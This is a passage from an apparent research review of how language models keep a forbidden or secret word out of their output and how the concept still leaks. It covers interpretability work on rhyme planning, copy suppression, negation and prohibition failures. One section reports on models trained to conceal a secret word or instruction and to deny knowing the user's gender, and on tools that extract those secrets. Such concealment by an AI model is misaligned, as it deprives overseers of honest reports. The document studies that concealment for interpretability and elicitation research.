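
Next, the researchers suppressed both candidate words and added features for "green", taken from another poem, at one token position at a time. The final word changed only when they did this at the line break. In 25 randomly chosen poems, adding "rabbit" or "green" features there made the line end with the added word in 70% of cases. After a first line about moonlight, adding "green" produced a line about a verdant meadow, and adding "rabbit" produced one about the path of a lone white rabbit.

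One of the printed lines comes closer to thematic leakage. After a first line about clouds and rain, adding the "rabbit" features produced "Soft and slow like a timid hare." The line never uses the word "rabbit", but it introduces a closely related animal through a simile. This is a single example, and the model had no instruction to avoid "rabbit".

Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Their transcoder may lack features for some words, or the model may not always choose its rhyme early.

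Most open models seem to choose a rhyme late. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, studied 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. In the larger ones, a probe at the line break could often predict the coming rhyme. To test whether the models used this information, they replaced the hidden state at the line break with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B, this changed the rhyme in up to 63% of samples (95% confidence interval 48 to 78%, from five pairs of prompts). It had little or no effect in the other 13 models, which still relied on the last word of the first line for the rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B, five attention heads carried the rhyme from that word to the line break.

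A secret could likewise affect a story in either way. The model might form a lasting representation of "violin" as the story begins and work from that, or its attention heads might attend to the word in the prompt again at each new token. A probe can find the concept early in the story in both cases, but editing the hidden state there would stop the leak only in the first case.

### Preparing for a word that never comes

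Hanna and Ameisen divide planning into two parts. In *forward planning*, an internal representation of a word causes the model to write that word later. In *backward planning*, the representation also causes the model to write a context that suits the word. A story that leaks the hidden word "violin" resembles backward planning without forward planning, since the model writes a context that suits the word without writing the word itself.

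Hanna and Ameisen's simplest example of backward planning is the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". The model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes the noun. In Alibaba's Qwen3 models, features for "accountant" are active at that point and raise the logit of "an". When Hanna and Ameisen set such features to zero, the models got fewer of the "an" sentences right. Multiplying the features' activity by five corrected many sentences the models had got wrong. If a rule then stopped the model from writing "accountant", it would already have written "an", and a reader would know that the missing noun begins with a vowel sound.

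The evidence for longer-range preparation is weaker. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the features for one rhyme with those for another at the end of a couplet's first line, the 14-billion-parameter model switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words leading up to it suited the new rhyme no better than the original words did. They also steered the models towards particular words as the models continued 100 children's stories. Larger models more often built a suitable phrase around the word, such as "in the night" or "had a recurring dream". These phrases are only a few words long, whereas the violin theme runs through an entire story.

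Leakage may not require planning, because a concept can activate related ones. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) reports a graph for the prompt "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", which Google's Gemma 2 2B continued with "Fork". Many features for rivers and streams were active, although the text had not mentioned water, and the model then wrote "of the Flathead River". The paper suggests that the river features reflect planning, but they could also be active through association alone, because "North Fork" is a common name for part of a river. The example is also highly selected, since GPT-5.4 picked ten graphs from 1,000 and this is one of the two that the researchers found interesting.

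A more basic difference is that the model is supposed to write the planned word in the rhyme case, where the "rabbit" features activate features that raise the logit of "rabbit". With a secret, the link from the concept's features to the word itself has to fail while the links to related words keep working, and no published graph shows this happening. Training also encourages a model to prepare for a word that is about to appear, since human writers do so and the model learns to predict their text, but it doesn't similarly encourage preparing for a word that never appears.

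A "violin" feature might affect later features in the same way whatever activated it. Both teams observed that the features for planned words represent the words themselves and respond to them in many kinds of text, not only during planning. Such features could therefore keep leading the model to mention bows and concert halls even when the prohibition stops it from writing "violin".

### Models trained to hint at a word

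*Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) examines the internals of models that keep a word secret. The researchers trained 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B to play Taboo, a game in which one player describes a word without saying it. Each version had its own secret word, such as "smile". The word never appeared in the training conversations or the prompt, so the model had to infer it from thousands of words of hints.

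While a model gave hints about a secret word, the researchers applied the logit lens and a sparse autoencoder at layer 32 of 42 and averaged the results over the response. The logit lens ranked the word first in 16.5% of trials and among the top five in 35%, compared with 12% and 35% for the autoencoder's features. A separate model that read only the hints guessed the word 54.5% of the time, so the text revealed more than these simple readings of the hidden state. In the "smile" model, the secret word's probability tended to peak at words such as "a" and "the", where a noun could follow.

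The team's second study, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), used three new Taboo models, whose secret words were "gold", "moon" and "flag". In each trial, a small model received a single response, either alone or with a list of words or descriptions from one of the tools, and made one guess at the secret. The table shows how often it was right. In the middle column, the tools read the original Gemma model, which had no secret, instead of the trained one.

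| Information given to the guesser | Response is a hint | Same, but tools read the original model | Response to a demand for the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response only | 42.1% | 42.1% | 1.1% |
| Plus top logit-lens words | 84.0% | 19.4% | 4.1% |
| Plus words closest to the active features | 84.7% | 8.9% | 2.9% |
| Plus descriptions of the active features | 62.4% | 19.0% | 1.4% |

With hints, the tools doubled the guesser's success. In the control, readings from the original model made the guesses worse, so the tools do not merely pick up the topic of the hint. A concept can thus be strongly active while a model writes about it without naming it.

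The last column shows that this activity depends on the task. When a user demanded the secret word, the model usually refused, and the tools found almost no trace of the word. Cywiński and colleagues explain that the model doesn't need to retrieve the secret to refuse. But a secret can be active during other denials. The same team also trained models to answer as if the user were a woman (or a man) while denying any knowledge of the user's gender. The guesser was right about 50% of the time from the denials alone, which is chance, and 87% of the time with descriptions of the active features.

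The training method affects these figures. For the second study, the researchers mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation, because an earlier draft had left it out and greatly overstated how well the tools worked on the Taboo models. They had trained the first 20 models only on the game, so those results may also be overstated.

A Taboo model is also a poor substitute for a model with a secret in its prompt. Its secret is stored in its weights, so no attention head can read it from an earlier instruction. Its task is to communicate the word through hints, whereas a model can write a short story without using its secret at all. The researchers also didn't turn down the "smile" feature to see whether the hints changed. Their only change to the hidden states was adding random noise, which doesn't target the secret and barely helped the guesser.

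The same study also tested a case closer to a secret held in context, using a version of Llama 3.3 70B. The model's prompt contained an encoded instruction, such as to answer in the style of a telegram, and the model was trained to follow the instruction without revealing it. The guesser had five attempts, and a judge scored the best one from 0 to 100 for similarity to the instruction. The average score was 24 from the response alone, 35 with words from the active features and 18.5 with words from the logit lens. So the tools can help with a secret that comes from the prompt, but less reliably. This model is still supposed to act on its secret, whereas a model given a forbidden word only has to avoid saying it.

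### Why a head reads the secret

An ordinary attribution graph has a gap that matters a great deal for secrets in prompts. Because it treats attention weights as constants, it could show that "violin" in the prompt raised the logit of "bow" in the story, but not why a head was reading "violin" at that moment. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, developed a way to fill this gap. They use sparse autoencoders to write the residual-stream vector at each position as a sum of feature vectors $d_m$, each multiplied by its activity. A head's attention score then splits into pairs of features:

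$$(x_i W_Q)\cdot(x_j W_K) \approx \sum_m \sum_n a_m(i)\, a_n(j)\; (d_m W_Q)\cdot(d_n W_K)$$

Each term combines one feature at position $i$, where the head is working, with one at position $j$, which it reads from. The formula leaves out bias terms and the autoencoder's errors. Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge of the graph.

The researchers applied the method to a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again, where Claude 3.5 Haiku writes "Sally". The ordinary graph showed only that the first "Sally" led to the second. The new method showed that the attention heads responsible attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from what these heads could match at "Sally", the model stopped repeating the name and gave other typical names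 for aunts.

In the violin story, the method could show why an attention head attends to the forbidden word. A feature for "a noun comes next" might match "violin" simply because it is a noun. Or heads might respond to the label "secret word", in which case calling the word secret would increase attention to it. The prohibition can't change the vectors at "violin", so it could affect this match only through features at the position the head is attending from.

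The analysis explains attention scores, but a head's attention weights also depend on the competing scores at every other position. Kamath and colleagues had to edit 3 to 10% of all heads to change the output, probably because other heads take over when some stop attending. In another example, error nodes kept them from tracing the earlier steps.

Simpler attention would make feature circuits easier to trace. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes retraining the small model GPT-2 so that most of its attention connections have no effect. In one graph, this reduced the number of relevant heads from more than forty to five, and the time needed to compute a graph fell from hours to minutes. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) instead describes dividing the space in which a head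 compares positions into a few interpretable parts.

### When a feature that steers is one the model uses

Many of the experiments above steer strongly with a feature and measure how the output changes. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, show why that isn't enough to establish that the model normally uses the feature. They studied a feature in Gemma 2 2B that is more active when a question concerns a person, film or place the model doesn't know. With strong steering, the model declined to answer 79% of such questions, up from 33%. But setting the feature to a value near the top of its natural range raised the share by only 1.5 percentage points, which is within the margin of error.

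They therefore propose tests that use only values the feature takes on ordinary inputs. Take a pair of inputs, $c_1$, which produces the behavior, and $c_0$, which usually doesn't. *Installation* copies the feature's value from $c_1$ into the run on $c_0$. *Removal* copies the value from $c_0$ into the run on $c_1$. If $B$ is the average behavior, then

$$\rho_{\text{install}} = \frac{B(c_0 \text{ with value from } c_1) - B(c_0)}{B(c_1) - B(c_0)}, \qquad \rho_{\text{remove}} = \frac{B(c_1) - B(c_1 \text{ with value from } c_0)}{B(c_1) - B(c_0)}$$

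A value of 1 means that the feature accounts for the whole difference. In a third test, *rescue*, the researcher disrupts an earlier part of the network, restores only the feature and measures how much of the behavior returns. A high installation score shows that the feature is sufficient for the behavior, and a high removal or rescue score shows that the model uses the feature.

| Representation | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
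|---|---|---|---|
| "Unknown entity" feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 | not tested |
| Known–unknown direction, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Known–unknown direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| 147 features for singular and plural, Pythia 70M | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

The last row shows that a set of features can pass all three tests. The Llama direction did not pass them all. Installing it reproduced most of the behavior, but removing it changed almost nothing, perhaps because other components carry the same information. Similarly, adding a "violin" direction might fill a story with music, while removing it at one position might leave the leak intact.

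By this standard, the evidence on rhymes is mixed. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed features by setting them to negative multiples of their normal activity, and Hanna and Ameisen multiplied rhyme features by up to seven. Both interventions show that the features can control the line, but not how much the model relies on them at normal strength. The "accountant" result is better evidence that the model relies on a feature, because zero is a sparse feature's usual value. Ma and Rui copied hidden states from real runs, which also kept the values within the natural range, but their result is about the whole hidden state, not any one feature.

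### From the secret word to the story

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published an attribution graph that follows a forbidden word from the prompt into a story, although the tools to do it exist. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library that draws attribution graphs for open models, and Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders that cover Qwen3 models up to 14 billion parameters. The first step would be to check whether one of these models leaks at all, since Holtzman and West detected no leakage in small Llama models.

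A story has several hundred tokens and each needs its own graph, so the researcher must choose a few. One good way would be to run the finished story through the model with and without the secret in the prompt, and pick the tokens whose probabilities differ most. One might be "workshop", where "kitchen" would have been more likely without the secret. The researcher would then use the graph to trace what causes the difference between the logits for those two words.

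For effects of a secret that don't depend on one word, Hanna and Ameisen suggest tracing back from a direction in the hidden state. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) does this with Concept-Targeted Attribution, which explains a probe's score instead of a token's logit. Applying this method to a probe for "violin" in the middle of the story would show which features and paths keep the concept detectable there. The researcher would still need the graph for "workshop" to tell whether the concept has any effect.

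The comparison should cover three prompts: one that never mentions violins, one that mentions them without a prohibition, and one that forbids them. Researchers normally delete weak edges from the graphs, but this comparison should use the complete graphs, because leakage may consist of many small shifts that the deletion could remove. Researchers should then test any feature that appears to carry the leak by installing and removing it, using values from the runs with and without the secret.

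If the prohibition acts only on the last step, forbidding the word should weaken only the edges that raise "violin" itself and leave the path from "violin" through "stringed instrument" to "bow" unchanged. If it acts earlier, the whole path should be weaker. The graph might also show whether the story contains hints or only influence, which we can't tell from the text alone. Features for riddles and guessing games on the path to "bow" would suggest that the model is writing clues. If the path contains only features for violins, wood and music, influence is more likely.

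## What the prohibition does inside the model

None of the stories in the secret-word experiment contained its secret word, although contextual entrainment should have made the word more likely. Something in the network must therefore lower the word's probability again.

### Heads that lower a word already in the context

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, found an attention head in GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model from 2019, that suppresses words copied from the context. Given the phrase "All's fair in love and", earlier layers copy "love" from the context and predict it again. In response, the head, which is in layer 10, attends back to "love" in the phrase and writes a vector that lowers that word's logit, making the correct word, "war", more likely.

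In the formula for a head's output, the weight $a_{ij}$ is large when the stream at position $i$ already points towards the token at position $j$, and $v_j \cdot u_t$ is negative for that same token. For 85% of tokens in the vocabulary, the head's weights put the token's own logit among the ten most reduced when the head attends to it.

To find out how much of the head's behavior this explains, McDougall and colleagues deleted everything else the head does. They then calculated

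$$\text{share explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{kept}}}{D_{\text{removed}}}$$

where $D$ measures how far the model's predictions move from the original ones, either with only copy suppression kept or with the head's whole direct effect removed. On ordinary web text, the share was 76.9%.

Copy suppression makes ablation experiments harder to interpret. If a researcher turns off the heads that copy a word, the suppressing head has less to respond to and lowers the word's probability less, which hides part of the ablation's effect. In one task with names, this accounted for 39% of the network's compensation for the disabled heads.

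The head responds to a prediction, not an instruction. It makes "love" less likely even though nobody has forbidden the word, and GPT-2 was not trained to follow instructions. A similar head could help keep "violin" out of a story, but something else would have to strengthen its effect when the prompt contains "do not mention".

The published version of *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) adds evidence of similar heads in Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Their individual effects are weaker, perhaps because larger models spread the work over more heads. The paper also reports that the GPT-2 head suppresses other forms of the word it attends to. When the attended token ranked among the ten most suppressed but not first, the top-ranked token was usually a variant, such as "prison" for "prisons". The paper counts differences in capitalization, plurals and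 words with a shared root as variants. For "violin", that would include "violins" and "violinist" but not "bow", so the results don't show whether the head also suppresses words related only by theme.

### How models combine "not" with a word

A prohibition also requires the network to combine "not" with whatever follows it. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied this in *How Language Models Process Negation*, using sentences such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". They considered two ways a network could complete this sentence with "dog". In *suppression*, the network raises the logits of animals in general and lowers those of amphibians. In *construction*, it builds a representation of "not an amphibian", which directly raises the logits of suitable animals.

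One study tested six models with roughly 7 billion parameters, none of them trained to follow instructions, on 648 pairs of sentences, one with a negation and one without. Llama 3.1 8B preferred the right answer in 95% of the positive sentences but only 51% of the negative ones. Yet adding "not" shifted its logits in the right direction in 97% of pairs. So the negation does affect the model, but often too weakly to change its answer.

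Zhou and colleagues traced the computation in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Early attention layers copy "not" to the position of the negated phrase, where a simple classifier can detect it almost perfectly by layer 4. In Llama, attention around layer 14 of 32 then carries the combined meaning to the end of the sentence. Feed-forward layers from about 17 to 25 turn that meaning into suitable words.

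The logit lens shows that the attention outputs raised the score of "solid" for "not a gas" and of "America" for "not in Asia". In over 80% of examples, an annotating model found at least one word that fits the negated phrase among the tokens raised most. In over 30%, it found words for the original concept among the tokens lowered most. Zhou and colleagues conclude that models use both methods but rely more on construction, which means raising words that fit the negated phrase. The two percentages aren't quite comparable, however, because far more words count as "not in Asia" than as "Asia", so matches for construction are easier to find.

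Other attention heads work against the negation. In Llama, heads around layer 17 raise "frog" simply because the sentence mentions amphibians. When Zhou and colleagues restricted the later layers' attention to the first and current tokens, accuracy on negative sentences rose from 51% to 68%. (They report the best result over all starting layers, so the gain is probably a little flattering.)

These sentences state facts, whereas a prohibition tells the model how to write. The word order can also differ. In "Do not mention violins", "not" comes first, so attention can copy it to "violins". In the secret-word prompt, the violin comes before the negation, so the network could combine the two only later, for instance at "this word".

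It is also unclear what alternative the model would construct for a secret. "Not a violin" leaves nearly everything as an option, unlike "not a gas," which leaves solids and liquids. If the scene already calls for a musical instrument, the natural alternative is a cello, so the story would still have a musical theme even if it never used the word "violin."

### How often a prohibition fails on one word

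Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, measured what happens when the forbidden word is the obvious answer. Rana used 2,500 prompts with a one-word answer, such as "The capital of France is ___" and "Spill the ___". They came in equal numbers from idioms, facts, common sense, creative descriptions and surreal scenes. Rana accepted a prompt only if a judge model that had not seen the intended answer gave the same one.

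Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers, answered each prompt with and without an added sentence such as 'Do not use the word "Paris" anywhere in your answer.' Rana sampled 16 answers per prompt under the prohibition, or 40,000 in all. (Rana reran every experiment for the paper's second version after finding errors in the first, so figures quoted from the first version are out of date.)

The main predictor is what Rana calls semantic pressure, the probability $P_0$ that the model would answer with the word if nobody had forbidden it:

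$$P_0 = \sum_{v} P(v \mid \text{prompt})\; P(\text{word ends} \mid \text{prompt}, v)$$

Here $v$ runs over spellings of the word, such as "Paris" and "PARIS". The second factor excludes longer words such as "Parisian". $P_1$ is the same probability under the prohibition, so $P_0 - P_1$ measures suppression.

| Probability without the prohibition | Prompts | Answers that use the word despite the prohibition |
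|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 1,004 | 5.4% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14.1% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21.4% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 21.9% |
| 0.8 and above | 903 | 43.9% |

The more likely the word was to begin with, the more often the prohibition failed. This relationship describes the averages well, but individual prompts vary widely.

The rate of 44% is high partly because the task's two instructions conflict. A model that must name the capital of France in one word without using "Paris" has to break the prohibition or give a poor answer. The result may therefore reflect this conflict as much as a weakness in suppression.

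Prohibitions work much better when other wordings are available. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had models play Taboo in Italian. The models had to describe the word on a card in up to 30 words, without using any word on a forbidden list. Forbidding the words raised the share of Gemma 3 4B's descriptions that avoided all of them and their variants from 34% to 91%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b reached 97% when it could reason before answering, and its remaining violations were all variants of forbidden words.

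Rana also compared the 624 prompts on which the prohibition failed with the 1,876 on which it worked. A prompt counts as a failure if the forbidden word appears in the answer when the model always picks the most probable token. Among prompts with $P_0$ of at least 0.8, the prohibition lowered the word's probability by an average of 0.90 in successes but only 0.19 in failures. Among those with $P_0$ below 0.2, it lowered the probability by 0.02 in successes and raised it by 0.41 in failures. As Rana points out, part of this gap follows from the definition, since a prompt can fail only if $P_1$ is high.

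Combining the two groups avoids that problem. On average, the prohibition lowered the probability of likely words by about 0.56 and raised that of unlikely words by slightly less than 0.01. The average for unlikely words rose because their probability had almost no room to fall in the successes and rose sharply in the 62 failures. A secret word is an unlikely next word at most points in a story. But each of Rana's prompts has a gap that the forbidden word fits, which makes naming it riskier than in most sentences of a story.

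### Where the word rises and falls

Before layer 22, the logit lens shows almost no sign that the model will answer with the forbidden word. From there, when there is no prohibition, the word's probability climbs in the same way for failures and successes. Under the prohibition, it keeps rising in failures, but in successes it rises until about layer 25 and then falls.

Rana then used direct logit attribution to divide the final logit among the network's parts. At the last layer, the contributions for likely words under the prohibition were as follows.

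| Outcome | Feed-forward layer | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | +12.4 | −0.8 |
| Success | +9.7 | −1.2 |

Attention lowers the forbidden word's logit in both failures and successes, while the feed-forward layer raises it by much more. Most of the difference between failures and successes comes from the feed-forward layer, whose contribution differs by about 2.8 logits between the two groups. That is a factor of 16 in the odds, compared with a factor of 1.5 for attention.

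So the direct effect of attention heads' copy suppression on the output can't be the whole explanation. Copy suppression could still act indirectly, because the feed-forward layer computes its output from the residual stream after attention has changed it. The figures also cover only the forbidden word. If the feed-forward layer raises the scores of every plausible answer by a similar amount, most of the +12.4 has no effect on the probabilities.

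To test for causal effects, Rana used activation patching on 250 prompts, 50 from each probability range. In the run with the prohibition, Rana replaced the residual stream at the position where the answer begins with the stream from the run without the prohibition, one layer at a time. The table shows how this changed the forbidden word's probability.

| Layer after which the stream was replaced | Successes | Failures |
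|---|---|---|
| 0 to 17 | less than 0.01 | less than 0.01 |
| 18 to 19 | +0.01 to +0.03 | −0.01 to 0 |
| 20 to 23 | +0.01 to +0.06 | −0.05 to −0.14 |
| 24 to 25 | +0.02 to +0.07 | −0.14 to −0.15 |
| 26 to 27 | +0.24 to +0.38 | −0.11 to −0.14 |

Rana concludes that the late layers carry the prohibition's effect. The largest change, +0.38 after layer 27, doesn't support this by itself. Layer 27 is the last layer, so replacing the stream there replaces the model's whole prediction, and the change equals the average suppression in these prompts.

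The rows above it are more informative. When the stream after layer 25 comes from a run without the prohibition, the word's probability in successes rises by at most 0.07. The last two layers can still attend to the prohibition in the prompt, and they evidently lower the word's probability almost as far as before, so most of the suppression seems to happen there.

When the model fails to avoid the forbidden word, replacing the residual stream has its full effect by about layer 23. By then, the stream already contains whatever the prohibition added in the word's favor, and the remaining layers don't add it again. So naming the word appears to raise its probability before the last layers can lower it.

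The negative signs in the last column don't describe failures in general, though. Rana sampled equally from each range, so failures with unlikely words make up a much larger share of the sample than of the full set. In those failures, the prohibition tends to raise the word's probability. In the full set, 438 of the 624 failures involve very likely words, whose probability the prohibition lowered on average.

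### Attention to the word doesn't predict failure

Averaged over all heads and layers, the model attended more to "Paris" than to "Do not" in 90% of failures and 93% of successes, so this can't be what distinguishes them. A researcher who had looked only at failures would probably have reported it as the cause.

A single attention head could still matter without showing up in Rana's average. But testing any such head, including those that Ramnauth and Scassellati singled out, would require the same comparison between failures and successes.

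A rise in the word's probability is more informative. The prohibition raised that probability in 27% of failures and 13% of successes. Because successes outnumber failures three to one, about 240 of the 410 prompts with a rise still succeeded. Prompts with a rise failed about 41% of the time, compared with 22% for the others.

In most failures, the prohibition suppresses the word too weakly rather than backfiring. In 40% of failures, it lowered the word's probability by more than 0.1, but the word remained the most likely answer. In another 33%, the probability barely changed or fell slightly.

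### Distracting text after the prohibition

Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, conclude that models told not to mention a word become more likely to write it. They built 5,000 prompts such as "Write about animals on a farm. Do not mention sheep." and followed each with up to 1,024 tokens of distracting text, which was either related to the topic, grammatical but nearly meaningless, or repetitive. They measured the probability that nine open models, from GPT-2 Small to GPT-OSS-20B, gave to the forbidden word.

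Their measure of rebound is

$$\Delta s(\ell) = \log_2 p(\text{word} \mid \ell) - \mu_{\text{base}}$$

where $\ell$ ranks the length of the distracting text from 0 to 1, and $\mu_{\text{base}}$ is the average of the same logarithm over the longest 5% of texts. A positive value means that the word is more likely after a shorter text than after the longest ones. Mann and colleagues argue that the prohibition has faded by then, which leaves the word's natural probability.

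But the longest prompts also contain the prohibition, and a transformer can still attend to it. The measure compares a word that has just appeared with the same word a thousand tokens back. A plain mention such as "The farm has sheep" could produce the same decline, because a recently used word tends to be more likely than one used several pages earlier. The result therefore doesn't show that forbidding the word raised its probability.

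Mann and colleagues also define a better measure that compares each prompt with a matched one that omits the prohibition, but their reported rebound figures use the first measure. Even the better measure couldn't separate the effect of forbidding a word from the effect of naming it, because the matched prompt would omit the word along with the prohibition.

Some of the general claims don't fit the detailed results either. According to the abstract, rebound grows with longer distracting text. But in the eight models that showed clear rebound, it fell to half its peak within the first quarter of the length range, and often within the first tenth. The abstract of a later version of *Don't Think of the White Bear* omits this claim but still reports that related text causes the strongest rebound and that repetition helps suppression. Yet only four of the nine models had the most total rebound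 across all lengths with related text, less with empty text, and the least with repetitive text. Total rebound was greatest with empty text in Qwen3 14B and with repetitive text in Bloom 560M.

GPT-OSS-20B is the clearest exception, with almost no rebound and even a negative value for repetition. Mann and colleagues suggest that its synthetic training data might explain this. Its training in following instructions could also explain it, since several of the other models, including GPT-2, Pythia and OPT, had no such training and would treat "Do not mention sheep" mainly as text about sheep.

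To find the attention heads responsible, the team then turned off heads one at a time, in Llama 3 8B Instruct only, and recorded how the forbidden word's logit changed. Heads in layers 0 to 7 mostly suppressed the word. The strongest amplifying heads were in layers 12 to 17, and 15 to 20 heads typically accounted for at least 80% of the total rebound effect. The experiment didn't include a prompt that mentions the word without forbidding it, so the amplifying heads could simply be the ones behind contextual entrainment.

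### Why the two studies point to different layers

Mann and colleagues place the important events in the middle of the network, and Rana places them near the end. They studied different models and tasks, but their different methods probably explain much of the disagreement.

Ablation credits a head with whatever later layers do with its output, whereas direct logit attribution credits those later layers. The same chain of steps can therefore seem to happen in the middle of the network in one study and near the end in the other. Mann and colleagues also tested only attention heads, so they couldn't have found the feed-forward effect, which was the largest in Rana's results.

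Rana's patching also measures total effects, but only at the position where the answer begins. Replacing the residual stream there after layer 14 changed almost nothing. Important computation may still happen in the middle layers at other positions, such as the words of the prohibition, where later layers can read the result.

Zhou and colleagues' results fit this account. They found that attention moves the negated meaning in the middle of the network and that later feed-forward layers turn it into words. Running the ablations and the patching on one model with the same prompts would test the account directly. If the middle heads matter because of what they write at earlier positions, turning them off only at the answer position should have little effect.

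### Is there a white-bear effect?

None of these experiments includes a condition that mentions the word without forbidding it, which is needed to test for a white-bear effect in the strong sense. Rana's baseline doesn't mention the word.

A concept is usually most active in a model's hidden state when the model is asked to write about it, less active when the model is told to suppress it, and least active when the prompt doesn't mention it. Ramnauth and Scassellati found this order in all three of their models, though their probes partly detect the words of the prompt.

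The order can be different for the word's probability in the output. When the word was the likely answer, Rana's prohibition usually made it much less probable than in a prompt that never mentioned it. In about 16% of all prompts, the prohibited word became more probable than it was without any mention, an effect called rebound.

Some of that rebound may come from mentioning the word rather than forbidding it. In the entrainment experiments, a single random word in the context gained about 4 logits without any prohibition. A prohibition that names the word instead of describing it also gives it this boost. If naming "Paris" raises its logit by 4 and "do not use" lowers it by 3, the logit ends up 1 higher than before, despite the suppression.

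So the white bear is a poor general model of what happens when a language model is told to avoid a word. Forbidding a word usually makes it less likely where it was likely before, and the cases of rebound look at least as much like incomplete suppression as like a thought that returns because of the effort to avoid it. Adding a condition to Rana's prompts that names "Paris" in the same place without forbidding it could settle this. If "Paris" is more probable when it is forbidden than when it is only named, that is a white-bear effect.

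### What happens to related words

If the network lowers mainly the forbidden word's own logit, and mainly in the last layers, related words such as "bow" should keep any boost they received earlier.

Several findings fit this. In Rana's successful cases, the forbidden word is still becoming more likely at layer 25, so the network can strengthen associated words through most of its layers before suppression takes hold. The GPT-2 head lowers the likelihood of a word and its variants, with no sign so far that it affects other words. It also acts only when the network is already predicting the word. "Violin" is a likely continuation of "She opened the case and saw a", so such a head would make it less likely. But "violin" isn't a candidate after "The shop smelled of", so "rosin" could become more likely there without triggering the head.

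Candussio and colleagues tested an extreme case where a program prevents the model from writing the forbidden words. In one version, the program backs up whenever the model writes a forbidden word and makes it choose another token. Gemma itself then read each description, and the word on the card was among its ten most likely guesses 17% of the time, compared with 11% for descriptions written under an ordinary prohibition. Blocking words at the output left the meaning at least as easy to recognise. But the game asks the model to convey that meaning, so the result is about deliberate hints and doesn't show that unintended influence survives in the same way.

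Other evidence suggests that the prohibition does more than lower one logit. In the secret-word experiment, the prohibition greatly reduced most models' two-text scores. Removing a single word from the output couldn't do that, though part of the drop probably comes from the wording of the baseline. Construction also works on meaning in the middle layers, where it could weaken or redirect the theme as well as the word.

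Rana's results support only part of the inference for stories. They show late suppression of one word in one model, in a task where the question calls for that word. In a story, the secret may be the only thing pointing towards "violin". Rana also didn't measure what happened to related words, even in the short answers.

On an open model that leaks the hidden concept, that measurement would require only the logits of "violin" and "bow" at each noun of a finished story, not an attribution graph. If the model suppresses only the word, forbidding "violin" should lower its logit compared with simply mentioning it, and leave the logit of "bow" unchanged.

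## Why avoiding a concept can also reveal it

An ordinary prohibition can suppress "violin" without suppressing related words such as "bow" and "strings". Holtzman and West tried a stronger instruction that covered related words too. It told the model to write about "something completely unrelated to this word" and to avoid any themes, imagery or word choices that a reader could associate with it.

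### Stories that lean the other way

In the two-text test, the reader now saw two stories that each avoided a different word. For most models, the reader usually picked the wrong story.

| Writer | Reader is right | Right if each answer is reversed | Reader told to look for avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 8.8% | 91.2% | 42.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.0% | 79.0% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25.0% | 75.0% | 59.5% |
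| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.0% | 74.0% | 34.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26.7% | 73.3% | 38.8% |
| Grok 4 | 30.3% | 69.7% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 47.5% | 52.5% | 48.3% |

A story that avoids "violin" tends to resemble violins less than a story that avoids "cactus" does. A reader who looks for the violin story by resemblance therefore tends to pick the cactus story, but a reader who knows this can choose the less similar story instead. Choosing this way recovers a clear signal for every model except DeepSeek. The most striking case is GPT-5.4. Readers could learn almost nothing from its stories under the ordinary prohibition, but its stories carried the clearest signal of all under the stronger one.

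Reversing the answers works only if the observer knows whether the stories lean toward the secret or away from it. The observer can find out by giving the same model some made-up secrets and checking whether the reader tends to guess right or wrong.

When Opus had to hide "patience", it wrote about a man who hurls a plate at the kitchen wall, drives at over ninety and smashes a desk, which is close to the opposite of patience. For Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, Holtzman and West also compared stories written to hide a secret word with stories from a prompt that contained no secret. The reader picked the story with the secret only 25% of the time for Grok 4 and 20% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the stories written to hide the word were further from it than the models' ordinary stories were.

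Under the stronger instruction, readers guessing freely named the exact word in only 2 of 210 trials, down from 45. This makes sense, because a greenhouse full of succulents suggests a handful of words, while a furious man with a broken desk rules out a handful and leaves thousands. But an observer often has a specific suspicion. In Holtzman and West's example, a company's financial assistant must not mention that the company is short of capital. Someone who already suspects the shortage has only one possibility to check.

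They also told some readers to look for "conspicuous absences". They report that this partly helped with Opus's stories and did little for the other models, but their figures show a larger gain for Grok 4, from 30% to 70%. For GPT-5.4, accuracy rose from 9% to 43%, but the reader's answers became less informative, because reversing them would have given the right answer 91% of the time before the instruction and only 57% after.

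Language models may be bad at noticing what a text leaves out. *AbsenceBench* (2025) found that they did poorly at detecting omitted information, especially when little was missing. Marking the gaps with placeholders helped substantially, but a story has no such placeholders.

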